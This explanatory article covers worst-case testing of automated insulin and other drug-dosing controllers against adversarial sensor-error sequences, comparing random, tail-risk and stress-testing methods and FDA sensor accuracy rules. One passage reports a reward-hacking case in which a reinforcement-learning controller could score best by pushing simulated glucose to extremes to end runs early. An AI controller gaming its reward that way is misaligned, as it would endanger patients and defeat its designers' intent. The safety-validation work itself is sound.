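# Testing medical AI controllers against worst-case sensor errors before deployment

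## How an error in a sensor becomes a wrong dose

Some medical devices measure a patient and adjust the treatment without waiting for a doctor or nurse. The controller is the software that turns each measurement into a dose. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as formulas, but more recently researchers have begun to train them, usually as neural networks that learn by trial and error on simulated patients. Both kinds depend on a sensor, and when the sensor is wrong, the dose can be wrong too. Worst-case testing measures how much harm can follow. The tester sets a limit on how wrong the sensor may be, and a search program looks for the errors within that limit that most harm a simulated patient. The aim is to find those errors and repair the controller before it is used to treat real patients.

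Insulin delivery is the running example. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets the body move glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it in doses that vary with meals, exercise and sleep. An automated insulin delivery system, also known as an artificial pancreas, handles some or all of this dosing.

### Once round the loop

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small worn sensor, estimates the patient's blood glucose, typically every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin, which is only a noisy proxy for blood glucose, as *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* points out. Glucose in this fluid also lags blood glucose by some minutes. The controller combines the new reading with earlier readings and the record of insulin already given to compute a dose, which a pump delivers under the skin.

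Insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes an insulin system that the researchers built and seven people used. The next CGM reading arrives after five minutes, when the latest dose has hardly begun to work, so it mostly reflects earlier meals and insulin. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because each dose changes the patient's glucose and so affects later readings. In six hours the controller computes 72 doses, most of them before the first has taken full effect.

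Many systems on the market are hybrids, which still rely on the user to report meals. A fully closed loop has to infer meals from the sensor readings.

The usual target for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and researchers score a controller largely by its "time in range", the share of the day that glucose stays within this range. Glucose above 180 is called hyperglycaemia, and glucose below 70 is called hypoglycaemia. Diabetes specialists also use a second, lower threshold of 54 mg/dL, below which the brain may be running short of fuel and the person needs sugar at once.

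Too much insulin is more dangerous in the short term than too little. Too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a complete lack of it can kill within days. Too much can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness, and can kill within hours. Venugopalan and colleagues note that insulin cannot be removed from the body once the pump has delivered it, and this matters most for a controller. A controller that has given too little can give more five minutes later, but one that has given too much can only stop and rely on the patient to eat something, which the patient can do only if awake and aware of the problem.

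### The loop in symbols

Let $s_t$ stand for the true state of the patient at step $t$. It includes blood glucose, but also the insulin still waiting under the skin and the food still in the gut. The sensor's reading is

$$o_t = h(s_t) + \delta_t$$

where $h(s_t)$ is the value that a faultless sensor would give and $\delta_t$ is the error. The controller has no access to $s_t$. It computes the dose $a_t$ from the history of readings and past doses,

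$$a_t = \pi(o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots\,;\ a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \ldots)$$

where $\pi$ is the treatment rule. The patient's body then produces the next state,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, c_t)$$

with $c_t$ for the carbohydrate eaten at that step. An error $\delta_t$ never touches the patient directly. It does harm only by changing $a_t$, which changes $s_{t+1}$ and everything after it.

Nobody can fully observe $s_t$ in a real person, so nobody knows $\delta_t$ exactly. A simulator stores both. It can also run the same day twice with the same patient and meals, changing only the sensor error, so any difference in the outcome comes from that error.

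### Virtual patients

For insulin, the function $f$ usually comes from the UVA/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes it as a set of 13 differential equations for glucose, insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Each virtual patient is a set of values for 36 physiological parameters. The simulator also models the sensor, including its error, and the pump, while the researcher supplies the controller.

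In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials (studies, usually on animals, that come before trials in people) of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report that the simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

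Early versions of the UVA/Padova simulator produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that this was because the model left out how a person's response to insulin shifts between morning and night. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added that variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. But many academic groups use a free copy called SimGlucose, which Lops, Ramdan and colleagues trace to the 2008 version in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*. With any version, a simulated failure leaves open whether a real patient would respond as the virtual one did.

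### What makes a controller learned

The plainest common form of $\pi$ is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Fox, Lee and colleagues write it, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), as a weighted sum:

$$a_t = k_P P_t + k_I I_t + k_D D_t$$

$P_t$ is how far the latest reading is above the target, $I_t$ is the sum of all deviations from the target so far, and $D_t$ is the change since the last reading. Engineers tune the three weights. Model predictive control (MPC) instead uses a simplified model of the patient to predict glucose some way ahead under various possible doses. It picks the series of doses with the best predicted outcome, gives the first dose, and repeats the process at the next reading. Both kinds of controller run in FDA-approved systems, as Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) note in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop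 artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. With either kind, an engineer can trace why a given reading led to a given dose.

A learned controller gets its dosing rule from training. Fox and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Their controller is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order and carries a running summary forward. At each step it receives the last 48 glucose readings and the last 48 insulin amounts, four hours of each at five-minute intervals, and outputs one number, the dose. Its inputs don't include information about meals.

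The training method, soft actor-critic, uses one network to choose doses and others to estimate how much reward will follow from each dose in a given situation. The first network shifts towards doses with higher estimates, while a bonus for variety keeps it exploring. The reward is the negative of a risk score that weighs low glucose more heavily than high, so 70 mg/dL counts as badly as 280. Because every reward was negative, the network could score best by driving glucose to extreme values, which ended the simulation early. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 points for any run in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL.

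A separate network was trained for each of the 30 virtual patients in the open-source simulator, in 300 rounds of 20 simulated days. That is more than 16 years of treatment per patient, much of it bad, which is why such a controller has to be trained in a simulator. In tests with random meals and ordinary sensor noise, the median time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 0.73% with the networks and 1.98% with a carefully tuned PID controller. Time above 180 mg/dL was slightly worse with the networks, at 26.2% against 24.7%.

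Two features of the design could help turn a sensor error into a wrong dose. The first is speed. The network gave most of its after-meal insulin within an hour of the meal, while PID took over 90 minutes. The network could act this quickly only because it had learned to recognise a meal from the pattern of readings, and a sensor that drifts upwards could produce much the same pattern when the patient has not eaten. The second is the largest permitted dose, which Fox and colleagues set for each patient at roughly a normal meal's worth of insulin in a single five-minute interval. The network could therefore give a meal-sized dose in response to sensor drift alone.

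They also trained a version that received the true state $s_t$ instead of the readings. Its median risk score was 3.58, against 6.50 for the version that used the CGM. The gap shows how much of the difficulty comes from having to infer the patient's state from limited data, but it does not isolate sensor error, because the true state also includes the food in the gut.

### Why one bad reading lasts

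Suppose, for example, that a patient's glucose is at its target of 120 mg/dL and that each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, but the sensor reads 180. A simple correction rule divides the apparent excess of 60 by 40 and gives 1.5 units. If nothing else changes, that dose will eventually lower the true glucose to about 60.

If the next readings are accurate, the controller cuts the background insulin as they fall. This feedback compensates for many errors, which is why closed loops can work with imperfect sensors. But $a_t$ cannot go below zero, so once the controller has stopped all delivery, it cannot counteract the 1.5 units already delivered, which keep acting for hours.

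The false reading also stays in the controller's memory, for a time that depends on the design. In the network of Fox and colleagues, it remains among the inputs for 48 consecutive doses. Zhao and colleagues feed their network one hour of glucose readings, while Lops and colleagues use only the current reading, its recent trend, the time of day and an estimate of the insulin still active. A shorter memory drops an error sooner but leaves the controller with less evidence that the reading was abnormal.

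A false reading also affects the dose from a PID controller. In the formula above, a reading that is 60 too high adds $60k_I$ to the dose at every later step, until deviations in the other direction cancel it. An engineer can calculate that effect by hand, but for a network with many thousands of weights, the practical way to find out what a false reading does is to run the network.

The network's inputs also include past insulin doses, which helps because the network can learn to give less when it has recently given a lot. In Fox and colleagues' design, however, the dose record covers four hours, while insulin can take up to six hours to absorb. An old dose may still be lowering glucose after it has dropped out of the inputs.

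So a single $\delta_t$ spreads through both the stored readings and the patient's body, and further errors can add to its effect in both. Suppose the sensor still reads 60 too high an hour later, when the first correction has begun to work. The controller then receives a normal or slightly raised reading while the patient's glucose is falling towards 70, and nothing in that reading would make it stop dosing. The timing of errors can therefore matter as much as their size, so a test has to examine whole sequences of errors within the limits the tester has set.

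### How near the clinic learned controllers are

Controllers that learned dosing by reinforcement learning have been tested mostly in simulators. Zhao and colleagues reported a median time in range of 87% for their controller, based entirely on tests in SimGlucose. In July 2026, Lops and colleagues presented a controller that pairs a reinforcement-learning network with a small language model as adviser, which they tested on ten virtual adults. Related work uses hospital records instead of a simulator for training. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin-dosing model trained on data from 5,228 patients.

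Small trials in people have begun. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of any kind of AI-assisted insulin dosing. Some tested advice to patients or doctors, and two tested neural networks that drive the pump by imitating an existing MPC algorithm. In the larger of these two, fifteen adults spent 20 hours on each system in a hotel. *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, from UVA Health, gives the time in range as 86% with the network and 87% with the original algorithm. The network needed about a sixth of the computing. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, suggests from this result that machine learning may for now help proven controllers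 run with less computing rather than replace them.

According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the network's doses differed from the original's by only 0.031 units an hour on average. This is close agreement on everyday readings, but weaker evidence of how well the doses match on rare ones.

At least one trial has been planned to test reinforcement learning in patients. In February 2025 the University of Virginia announced FDA approval to test a feature trained this way in 16 adults, as an addition to an existing controller (*New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care*). A computer simulation helped win that approval. The trial's registry entry, on CenterWatch as *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control Algorithm*, listed it as recruiting in May 2025. The trial is not among the seven that Rodrigues and colleagues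 found. The company MiniMed (2026) still labelled its fully closed-loop technology investigational when it announced FDA clearance for a new pump that November.

### The same loop with other drugs

In anaesthesia, a monitor turns brain activity into an index of unconsciousness, and the controller uses that index to set the flow of the anaesthetic propofol. *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown, 2020) describes a network trained on simulated patients to do this, with a new decision every five seconds. In blood pressure support, the sensor is a pressure line or cuff, and the controller sets the dose of a drug that tightens the blood vessels. In cancer drug scheduling, scans and blood tests take the place of the sensor, and the controller decides how much of a drug to give, or whether to pause it, over weeks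 or months.

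## Why the test looks for the most harmful errors

A CGM produces 288 readings a day. Even if each reading could only be right, too high by a fixed amount, or too low by the same amount, a single day would allow about $10^{137}$ different error sequences. A tester can run only a tiny fraction of these. Testers usually choose them by drawing errors at random, in roughly the proportions expected in use. Worst-case testing instead searches for the most harmful sequence.

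In symbols, let $\delta = (\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_T)$ be one error sequence, $\Delta$ the error set (every sequence the test permits) and $H(\delta)$ the harm to the virtual patient when the sensor makes those errors. The test looks for the worst-case harm,

$$H^* = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} H(\delta)$$

The next section covers how the tester chooses $\Delta$ and $H$. Even a very simple choice of each shows why this maximum is useful.

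### Twelve readings and one dose

Take a patient whose true glucose is flat at 120 mg/dL and falls by 40 for each unit of insulin. The controller is a toy with a target of 110. It averages the last six readings ($B$) and the six before those ($A$), assumes that the change from $A$ to $B$ will continue for another 30 minutes, and doses on the result:

$$\text{forecast} = B + (B - A) = 2B - A, \qquad \text{dose} = \frac{\text{forecast} - 110}{40}$$

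It gives nothing if the forecast is below 110. Any reading may be wrong by up to 15%, which at a true value of 120 means 18 mg/dL either way. Here is where glucose ends up once a single dose has fully acted:

| Errors in the twelve readings | Forecast (mg/dL) | Dose (units) | Final glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.25 | 110 |
| All 15% high | 138 | 0.70 | 92 |
| Alternately 15% high and 15% low | 120 | 0.25 | 110 |
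| Six 15% high, then six 15% low | 66 | 0 | 120 |
| Six 15% low, then six 15% high | 174 | 1.60 | 56 |

Every reading in the last four rows is wrong by 15%, so a measure of sensor accuracy that averages the size of the errors would be the same for all four. But the patient's final glucose ranges from 56 to 120, and 56 is barely above the lower hypoglycaemia threshold of 54.

The spread comes from the formula, which doubles any error in the recent readings and subtracts any error in the older ones. When all the readings are 18 too high, the two effects partly cancel and the forecast is 18 too high. When the older readings are 18 too low and the recent ones 18 too high, the effects add up and the forecast is $2 \times 18 + 18 = 54$ too high. A constant error would have to reach 45% to throw the forecast off by as much. The pattern of the errors over time matters more here than their size, because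 the controller reacts to trends and this pattern looks like one.

Real sensors can produce something like half of this pattern. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues list pressure on the sensor, calibration errors and dropouts among the known causes of bad CGM readings. If someone sleeps on the sensor for half an hour and then rolls over, it might give six low readings followed by six accurate ones. If the low ones are 18 too low, the toy controller forecasts 138 and the patient ends at 92. The result is the same as with a sensor that reads 15% high throughout, although no reading here was too high.

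The controller keeps dosing after the one dose shown in the table. Five minutes after the 1.6 units, the insulin has hardly begun to act, so true glucose is still about 120 and the faulty sensor still reads 138. One low reading drops out of the older group and a high one takes its place, which raises that group's average from 102 to 108. The new forecast is 168, and the controller gives another 1.45 units.

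If the controller does not subtract the insulin already on its way, the patient has now received 3.05 units, which should lower glucose by 122 mg/dL, to an impossible −2 mg/dL. The rule that each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL is a straight-line approximation that holds only over a modest range, and the second dose takes the model outside it. The −2 is therefore a sign of danger, but it doesn't predict how low a real patient's glucose would go. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had a subtler version of this problem with a much better model, which left out the body's defences against low glucose. They accept that this may make it less accurate when glucose is low. A controller that subtracted active insulin would have given no second dose, because the 1.6 units still on the way exceed the 1.45 units it calculated.

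### How long random testing would take to find it

Suppose the tester instead draws the twelve errors at random, independently and uniformly between −18 and +18. The forecast then has a standard deviation of about 9.5 mg/dL. The final glucose falls below 70 only if the forecast is too high by at least 40 mg/dL, or 4.2 standard deviations.

The exact chance of that is about 1 in 1.2 million decisions. The bell curve overestimates it at about 1 in 80,000 because it ignores the hard limit on each error, which matters this far from the centre. A random test of ordinary size would almost certainly find no case in which the toy controller causes hypoglycaemia in this patient.

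How much should a clean record reassure anyone? Suppose the true chance of failure in one run is $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) brought this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. The highest true rate compatible with their records ranged from 4 injuries in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

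The exact formula is better for small samples, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends reporting the resulting uncertainty. If none of ten patients has an adverse event, the upper limit on the adverse event rate is 26%.

Simulated trials are often not much larger than surgical ones. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) tested an insulin controller on 100 virtual patients over three days in each of three scenarios, varying the patients' physiology, their meals, and then both. Even if the controller succeeded for every patient in one scenario, its true failure rate could still be 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the toy controller fails in no more than 1 in 1.2 million decisions, a tester would need about 3.6 million independent decisions without a failure. Successive decisions for one patient are not independent, because they share eleven of their twelve readings.

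Random testing can still find failures, and the best evidence comes from an insulin controller. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested an overnight system, which applied hand-written rules to a 30-minute glucose forecast, against ten properties, such as whether it could restart insulin while glucose was still below 70. They allowed each of about 120 CGM readings to be wrong by up to 20 mg/dL in either direction, and also varied meals and mealtime insulin. Random sampling found violations of eight of the ten properties, while simulated annealing, a guided search method, did less well. Under such wide limits, failures were evidently common enough for random sampling to find them.

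The random simulations found no violations of the other two properties, but this is weak evidence that the properties always hold. One property was that the controller never orders extra insulin when glucose is at or below 80. It did not do so in 750 simulations, which took about seven and a half hours. By the rule of three, it could still happen on up to 0.4% of simulated nights. If real nights resembled the random ones, that would be more than one night a year for each user.

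### The probabilities are seldom known

The rule of three limits the failure rate only under the probabilities that the tester sampled from. This is a serious problem for any test based on sampling, because nobody knows well how likely whole sequences of sensor error are.

In the toy example, the chance of ending below 70 depends heavily on whether errors persist. With independent errors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −18 and +18, the chance is 1 in 1.2 million. Suppose instead that each error is drawn from the same range but lasts half an hour before another replaces it. At a decision where the error changes between the controller's two groups of readings, all six older readings share one error and all six recent readings share another, and the chance is about 1 in 26. Any single reading has the same distribution in both cases, so a study that compared isolated CGM readings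 with blood tests could not distinguish them. That would require a record of how errors develop over time.

A true maximum does not depend on these probabilities at all. If $H^*$ is tolerable, then so is the harm from every sequence in the error set, and the average harm must be tolerable too, however likely or unlikely each sequence turns out to be:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\,[H(\delta)] \le H^* \quad \text{for every probability distribution } p \text{ on } \Delta$$

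The method's main attraction is that it supports such a strong claim about a medical device. The claim would still hold for a new sensor with different error statistics, as long as the errors stayed within $\Delta$.

The claim needs the actual maximum, but a search may not find it. We can read the toy controller's worst pattern off its formula, but there is usually no such shortcut for a neural network. The search returns the worst sequence it found, whose harm may be well below $H^*$. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification can handle much larger systems than verification but generally cannot prove that no failure exists. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists as an open question how sure we can be that a system is safe when a search finds no failures.

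If a search finds a harmful sequence of sensor errors, it proves that the simulated controller can fail, since anyone can rerun the sequence and check. Finding no such sequence is weaker evidence that the controller is safe, and its value depends on how good the search was.

### What one bad sequence tells an engineer

A harmful sequence is useful for repairing a controller as well as judging it because, unlike a figure for average time in range, it comes with a complete record of readings, doses and true glucose that can be used to trace the cause. When the overnight controller of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues restarted insulin in a patient whose glucose was below 70, the record showed that the pattern of sensor errors had raised the controller's forecast, which switched the pump back on. They proposed either making the forecast less sensitive to noise or requiring glucose to rise above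 some minimum before delivery resumes. Across the eight violated properties, they judged the pattern of CGM error to be the most important cause.

One sequence exposes only one weakness, though. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) observes that falsification methods tend to find a single kind of failure rather than the full range. A tester who fixes only that failure may leave a slightly less harmful one with a quite different cause. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran their search up to seven times for each property, partly to avoid this problem.

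### Is the worst case a fair test?

An obvious objection to this test is that it seems unreasonable to judge a controller against errors that a search program has tailored to it. Errors from a real sensor are not designed to exploit the controller's formula.

The test uses an adversary to find the most harmful errors in the error set. It doesn't predict what a typical patient will experience, so the complaint is not decisive. A patient who encounters one of these errors by accident is harmed just as much. Even rare errors can happen often when a controller makes many decisions. If a controller made 288 decisions a day for each of 10,000 people, an event with a 1 in 1.2 million chance per decision would happen two or three times a day.

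Sensor errors can depend on the patient's condition. Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka (2011), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, note that continuous glucose monitors lose accuracy when glucose is low or changing rapidly, which is when a wrong dose matters most. Random errors that ignore the patient's state are therefore less dangerous than real ones in at least this respect.

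A better objection is that the worst case may be extremely unlikely. In the toy example, the sensor has to read 15% low for half an hour, then jump to 15% high at the next reading and stay there. An engineer could reasonably answer that no working CGM behaves that way, and engineers will soon ignore a test that produces only such sequences.

*Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving, in which cruise control is supposed to keep a safe distance from the car in front. If the test lets that car reverse down the motorway, no cruise control can pass, so finding a failure is trivial. The paper therefore makes the adversary obey explicit rules about what the surroundings can do.

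Limiting how quickly the error can change also works here. If the sensor's error can change by at most one percentage point between readings, the worst permitted sequence starts 7% high, climbs to 15% over the next eight readings and stays there. The forecast is 143, the dose is 0.84 units, and the patient ends at about 87 instead of 56. That is only slightly worse than the 92 that results from a constant 15% error, because the errors can no longer create a false steep trend. The limit on the size of the errors is unchanged. Data are needed to determine whether the errors of real sensors change by no more than one point per reading.

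This reply is sound, but it makes the test depend heavily on the choice of limits. If they are too loose, the test finds unrealistic failures, and if they are too tight, it may miss real ones. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the evidence that treatment rules need before use, Zhao (2026) warns that a mathematical worst case gives false comfort if it excludes the change that happens after deployment. For example, passing a test that limits errors to one point per reading doesn't show that a controller can handle a sensor whose readings jump further when the wearer rolls over in bed.

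Some failures are plausible but would happen with any controller, so an engineer learns little from them. Lee and colleagues describe a "differential" search that can filter these out. It runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which the new one fails and the baseline does not. They used it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with its predecessor. A tester could compare a learned insulin controller with a PID controller in the same way.

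Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly compared their controller with no controller, keeping the patient, meals and mealtime insulin the same. In about four and a half hours they found two cases in which the patient became hypoglycaemic with the controller on but stayed above 80 with it off. Those cases are hard to dismiss as bad luck that no design could have prevented.

The strongest practical objection is that a controller built to withstand the worst errors may be too cautious for ordinary readings, which are what patients have nearly all the time. If the toy controller ignores the trend and doses only on the recent average, its worst result improves from 56 to 92. But if glucose really is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute after a meal, the original controller calculates a difference of 60 between its two groups of readings and gives 1.5 units more insulin at that moment than the cautious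 version does. The cautious version gives that insulin later, so the patient spends longer above 180. The published tests described later measure this drawback in trained controllers.

An extremely cautious controller could prevent sensor errors from causing an overdose by giving no insulin, but this would kill the patient. So nobody should choose a controller on its worst case alone, at least when the harm measure counts only low glucose.

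But designers still choose the repair, and they can often fix a specific failure with little loss of everyday performance. Subtracting active insulin would have blocked the toy controller's second dose and left the first unchanged. Requiring glucose to recover before insulin resumes, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest, affects only patients whose pump has already stopped. If a repair would substantially worsen everyday performance, the designer can decide against it, knowing the drawbacks of both options.

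### Other ways to choose the errors

Average-case testing measures how well the controller works from day to day, which matters most to the typical patient. With independent random errors, the toy controller keeps its patient at an average of about 109 mg/dL, almost exactly on target. That average is correct and useful, but it does not reveal the 56 mg/dL result. Zhao similarly notes that a good average can hide harm to a small group of patients.

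Developers therefore often add difficult scenarios by hand. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) tested an insulin controller in nine such scenarios, which it compares to the stress tests that regulators see before they allow a trial in people. In one, the patient's programmed background insulin was 25% too high throughout. In another, days of random error in the patient's carbohydrate counts alternated with days of consistent over- or underestimation. Elleri and colleagues were already recommending simulation in 2011 for events too rare or too dangerous to study in patients, such as large calibration errors and sensor dropouts.

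Scenarios like these are realistic and easy to explain to a clinician, but someone has to think of them first. A tester might well try a sensor that reads 15% high, record a final glucose of 92, and move on.

Tail-risk measures fall between the average and the maximum. The best known, conditional value at risk, averages the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the toy controller with independent errors, final glucose averages about 91 over the worst 5% of decisions. This measure reflects bad outcomes, but no single freak sequence determines the result, so it suits a designer who has to balance safety against everyday performance. It still depends on the probabilities of the errors and on the choice of 5%. The same controller would score much worse if the errors were persistent instead of independent.

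Estimating the tail also runs into the sampling problem again, because few random runs land there. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe direct random sampling as both inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures. The standard remedy is importance sampling. The tester draws error sequences from an altered distribution $q$ that produces failures often, and then corrects for having done so:

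$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\delta^{(i)})\,\frac{p(\delta^{(i)})}{q(\delta^{(i)})}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, and $p$ is the distribution of errors in real use. A failing sequence that $q$ produces a thousand times more often than $p$ counts as a thousandth of a failure. The result estimates how often the controller will fail, which a worst-case search cannot do. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider such estimates important for certification. But the estimate depends on $p$, so if $p$ is inaccurate, the estimate will be too.

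The closest rival to maximal harm is adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues set out. It too uses an adversary, but one that looks for the most probable failure instead of the most harmful sequence. In the notation used here, it seeks

$$\max_{\delta}\ p(\delta) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Lee and colleagues argue that in many fields a failure is almost always reachable, so we learn little from knowing that one exists. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) likewise argues that likely accidents deserve attention first, because no driver can avoid every accident.

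Searching for the most probable failure and searching for the most harmful errors would give different sequences. Suppose the toy controller's sensor has independent, bell-shaped errors of equal spread, and a final glucose of 70 mg/dL or less counts as failure. The most probable failure is then six readings that are 8 mg/dL too low followed by six that are 16 too high, which brings the patient to exactly 70. The most harmful sequence follows the same pattern with larger errors and brings the patient to 56. An engineer would probably take the milder sequence more seriously, and would learn much the same from it about what is wrong with the controller. The harsher one also shows how low the patient's glucose can fall, which the search for the most probable failure doesn't show because going below 70 would take less probable errors.

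Likelihood weighting also has practical drawbacks. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that an adversary rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and repeat the same types, so favoring likely failures does not by itself remove unhelpful ones. Adding domain knowledge to the search helped.

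For a CGM, the larger difficulty is again estimating the probabilities. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. But calibration errors and pressure on the sensor last for many readings, so that assumption would make a long run of errors in one direction look far less likely than it is, and the search would tend to miss it. A tester who wants to rank failures by likelihood first needs a model of how sensor errors persist. Without one, it is safer to search for the most harmful sequence and then judge how plausible it is. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly wrote, after finding violations, that it was essential to give each one a likelihood score before deciding which to fix.

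## Choosing the error limits and the measure of harm

The tester has to choose the error set $\Delta$ and the harm measure $H$ before the search begins. Either choice can determine whether a controller passes, so both need supporting evidence. For a CGM, the natural starting point for $\Delta$ is the accuracy that regulators require.

### The accuracy rules for glucose sensors

The FDA uses the term "integrated CGM" for a sensor that can send its readings to other devices, including automated insulin systems. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out what the developer must show in a clinical study that compares the sensor with laboratory measurements of blood. Most of the requirements are shares of readings that must fall within a band around the laboratory value:

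| CGM reading | Narrow band | Share required | Wide band | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | over 85% | ±40 mg/dL | over 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15% | over 70% | ±40% | over 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | over 80% | ±40% | over 99% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20%. The study has to give 95% confidence that the true share is above each figure.

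All of these figures are percentiles. For readings between 70 and 180, the 70th percentile of the error must be below 15% and the 99th below 40%, but the table sets no limit on the largest 1% of errors. In a day of 288 such readings, 86 could be more than 15% wrong, and two or three of those could be more than 40% wrong. A tester who sees "70% within 15%" and caps every error at 15% is treating a fairly ordinary error as the largest possible one.

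Capping errors at the 99th percentile is better, but it still leaves out most days. If errors were independent, all 288 of a day's readings would stay within the cap on only about 6% of days ($0.99^{288}$). Real errors persist from one reading to the next, so the readings that exceed the cap are concentrated in fewer days, and those days are worse.

The shares also don't restrict when errors occur. Suppose a sensor is exact for 17 hours a day and reads 18% too high for the seven hours its wearer is asleep. About 71% of its readings are within 15% and all are within 20%, so if the readings stay between 70 and 180, the sensor meets every share that applies. The shares also don't prevent a few people from getting most of the errors. If one sensor in ten were 18% out on every reading, the study could still succeed as long as fewer than 22% of the other sensors' readings were more than 15% out.

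Only two of the accuracy requirements are absolute. When the sensor reads below 70, no laboratory value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. These limits are so loose that a reading of 185 complies when the true value is 72, an error of 113. They also apply only to the readings in the study, so the rule of three limits what we can infer from them about sensors in everyday use.

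Two more requirements limit errors in the rate of change. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and no more than 1% may show it falling by more than 1 when it is really rising by more than 2. In the first case, over five minutes, the reading rises by more than 5 mg/dL while the true value falls by more than 10, so the error changes by more than 15 mg/dL from one reading to the next. Testers can use this as a rough scale for sudden jumps in the error. But the requirements cover only fast changes that the sensor reports in the wrong direction. A sensor that shows a steep rise when glucose is flat doesn't breach them, and neither would the pattern of low and then high readings that misled the toy controller.

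### Types of error set

The regulation therefore gives the tester some useful magnitudes but no error set. To build one, it helps to start from the ways a sensor can fail. In the table, $h_t$ is short for $h(s_t)$, the faultless reading.

| Error set | Formula | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each reading | $\lvert\delta_t\rvert \le \varepsilon$, or $\lvert\delta_t\rvert \le \varepsilon h_t$ | General inaccuracy |
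| Cap on change | $\lvert\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\rvert \le \rho$ | Gradual changes in the sensor or the tissue around it |
| Constant bias | $\delta_t = b$, with $\lvert b\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | Wrong calibration, or a faulty batch |
| Slow drift | $\delta_t = b + rt$, with $\lvert r\rvert \le r_{\max}$ | A sensor that loses sensitivity with age |
| A few bad readings | $\delta_t \ne 0$ at no more than $k$ steps | Isolated electrical spikes |
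| One bad spell | $\delta_t = 0$ except during $L$ successive steps | Pressure on the sensor during sleep |
| Stuck signal | $o_t = o_{t_0}$ for the next $L$ steps | A frozen transmitter or app |
| Missing signal | No $o_t$ for $L$ steps | A lost connection |

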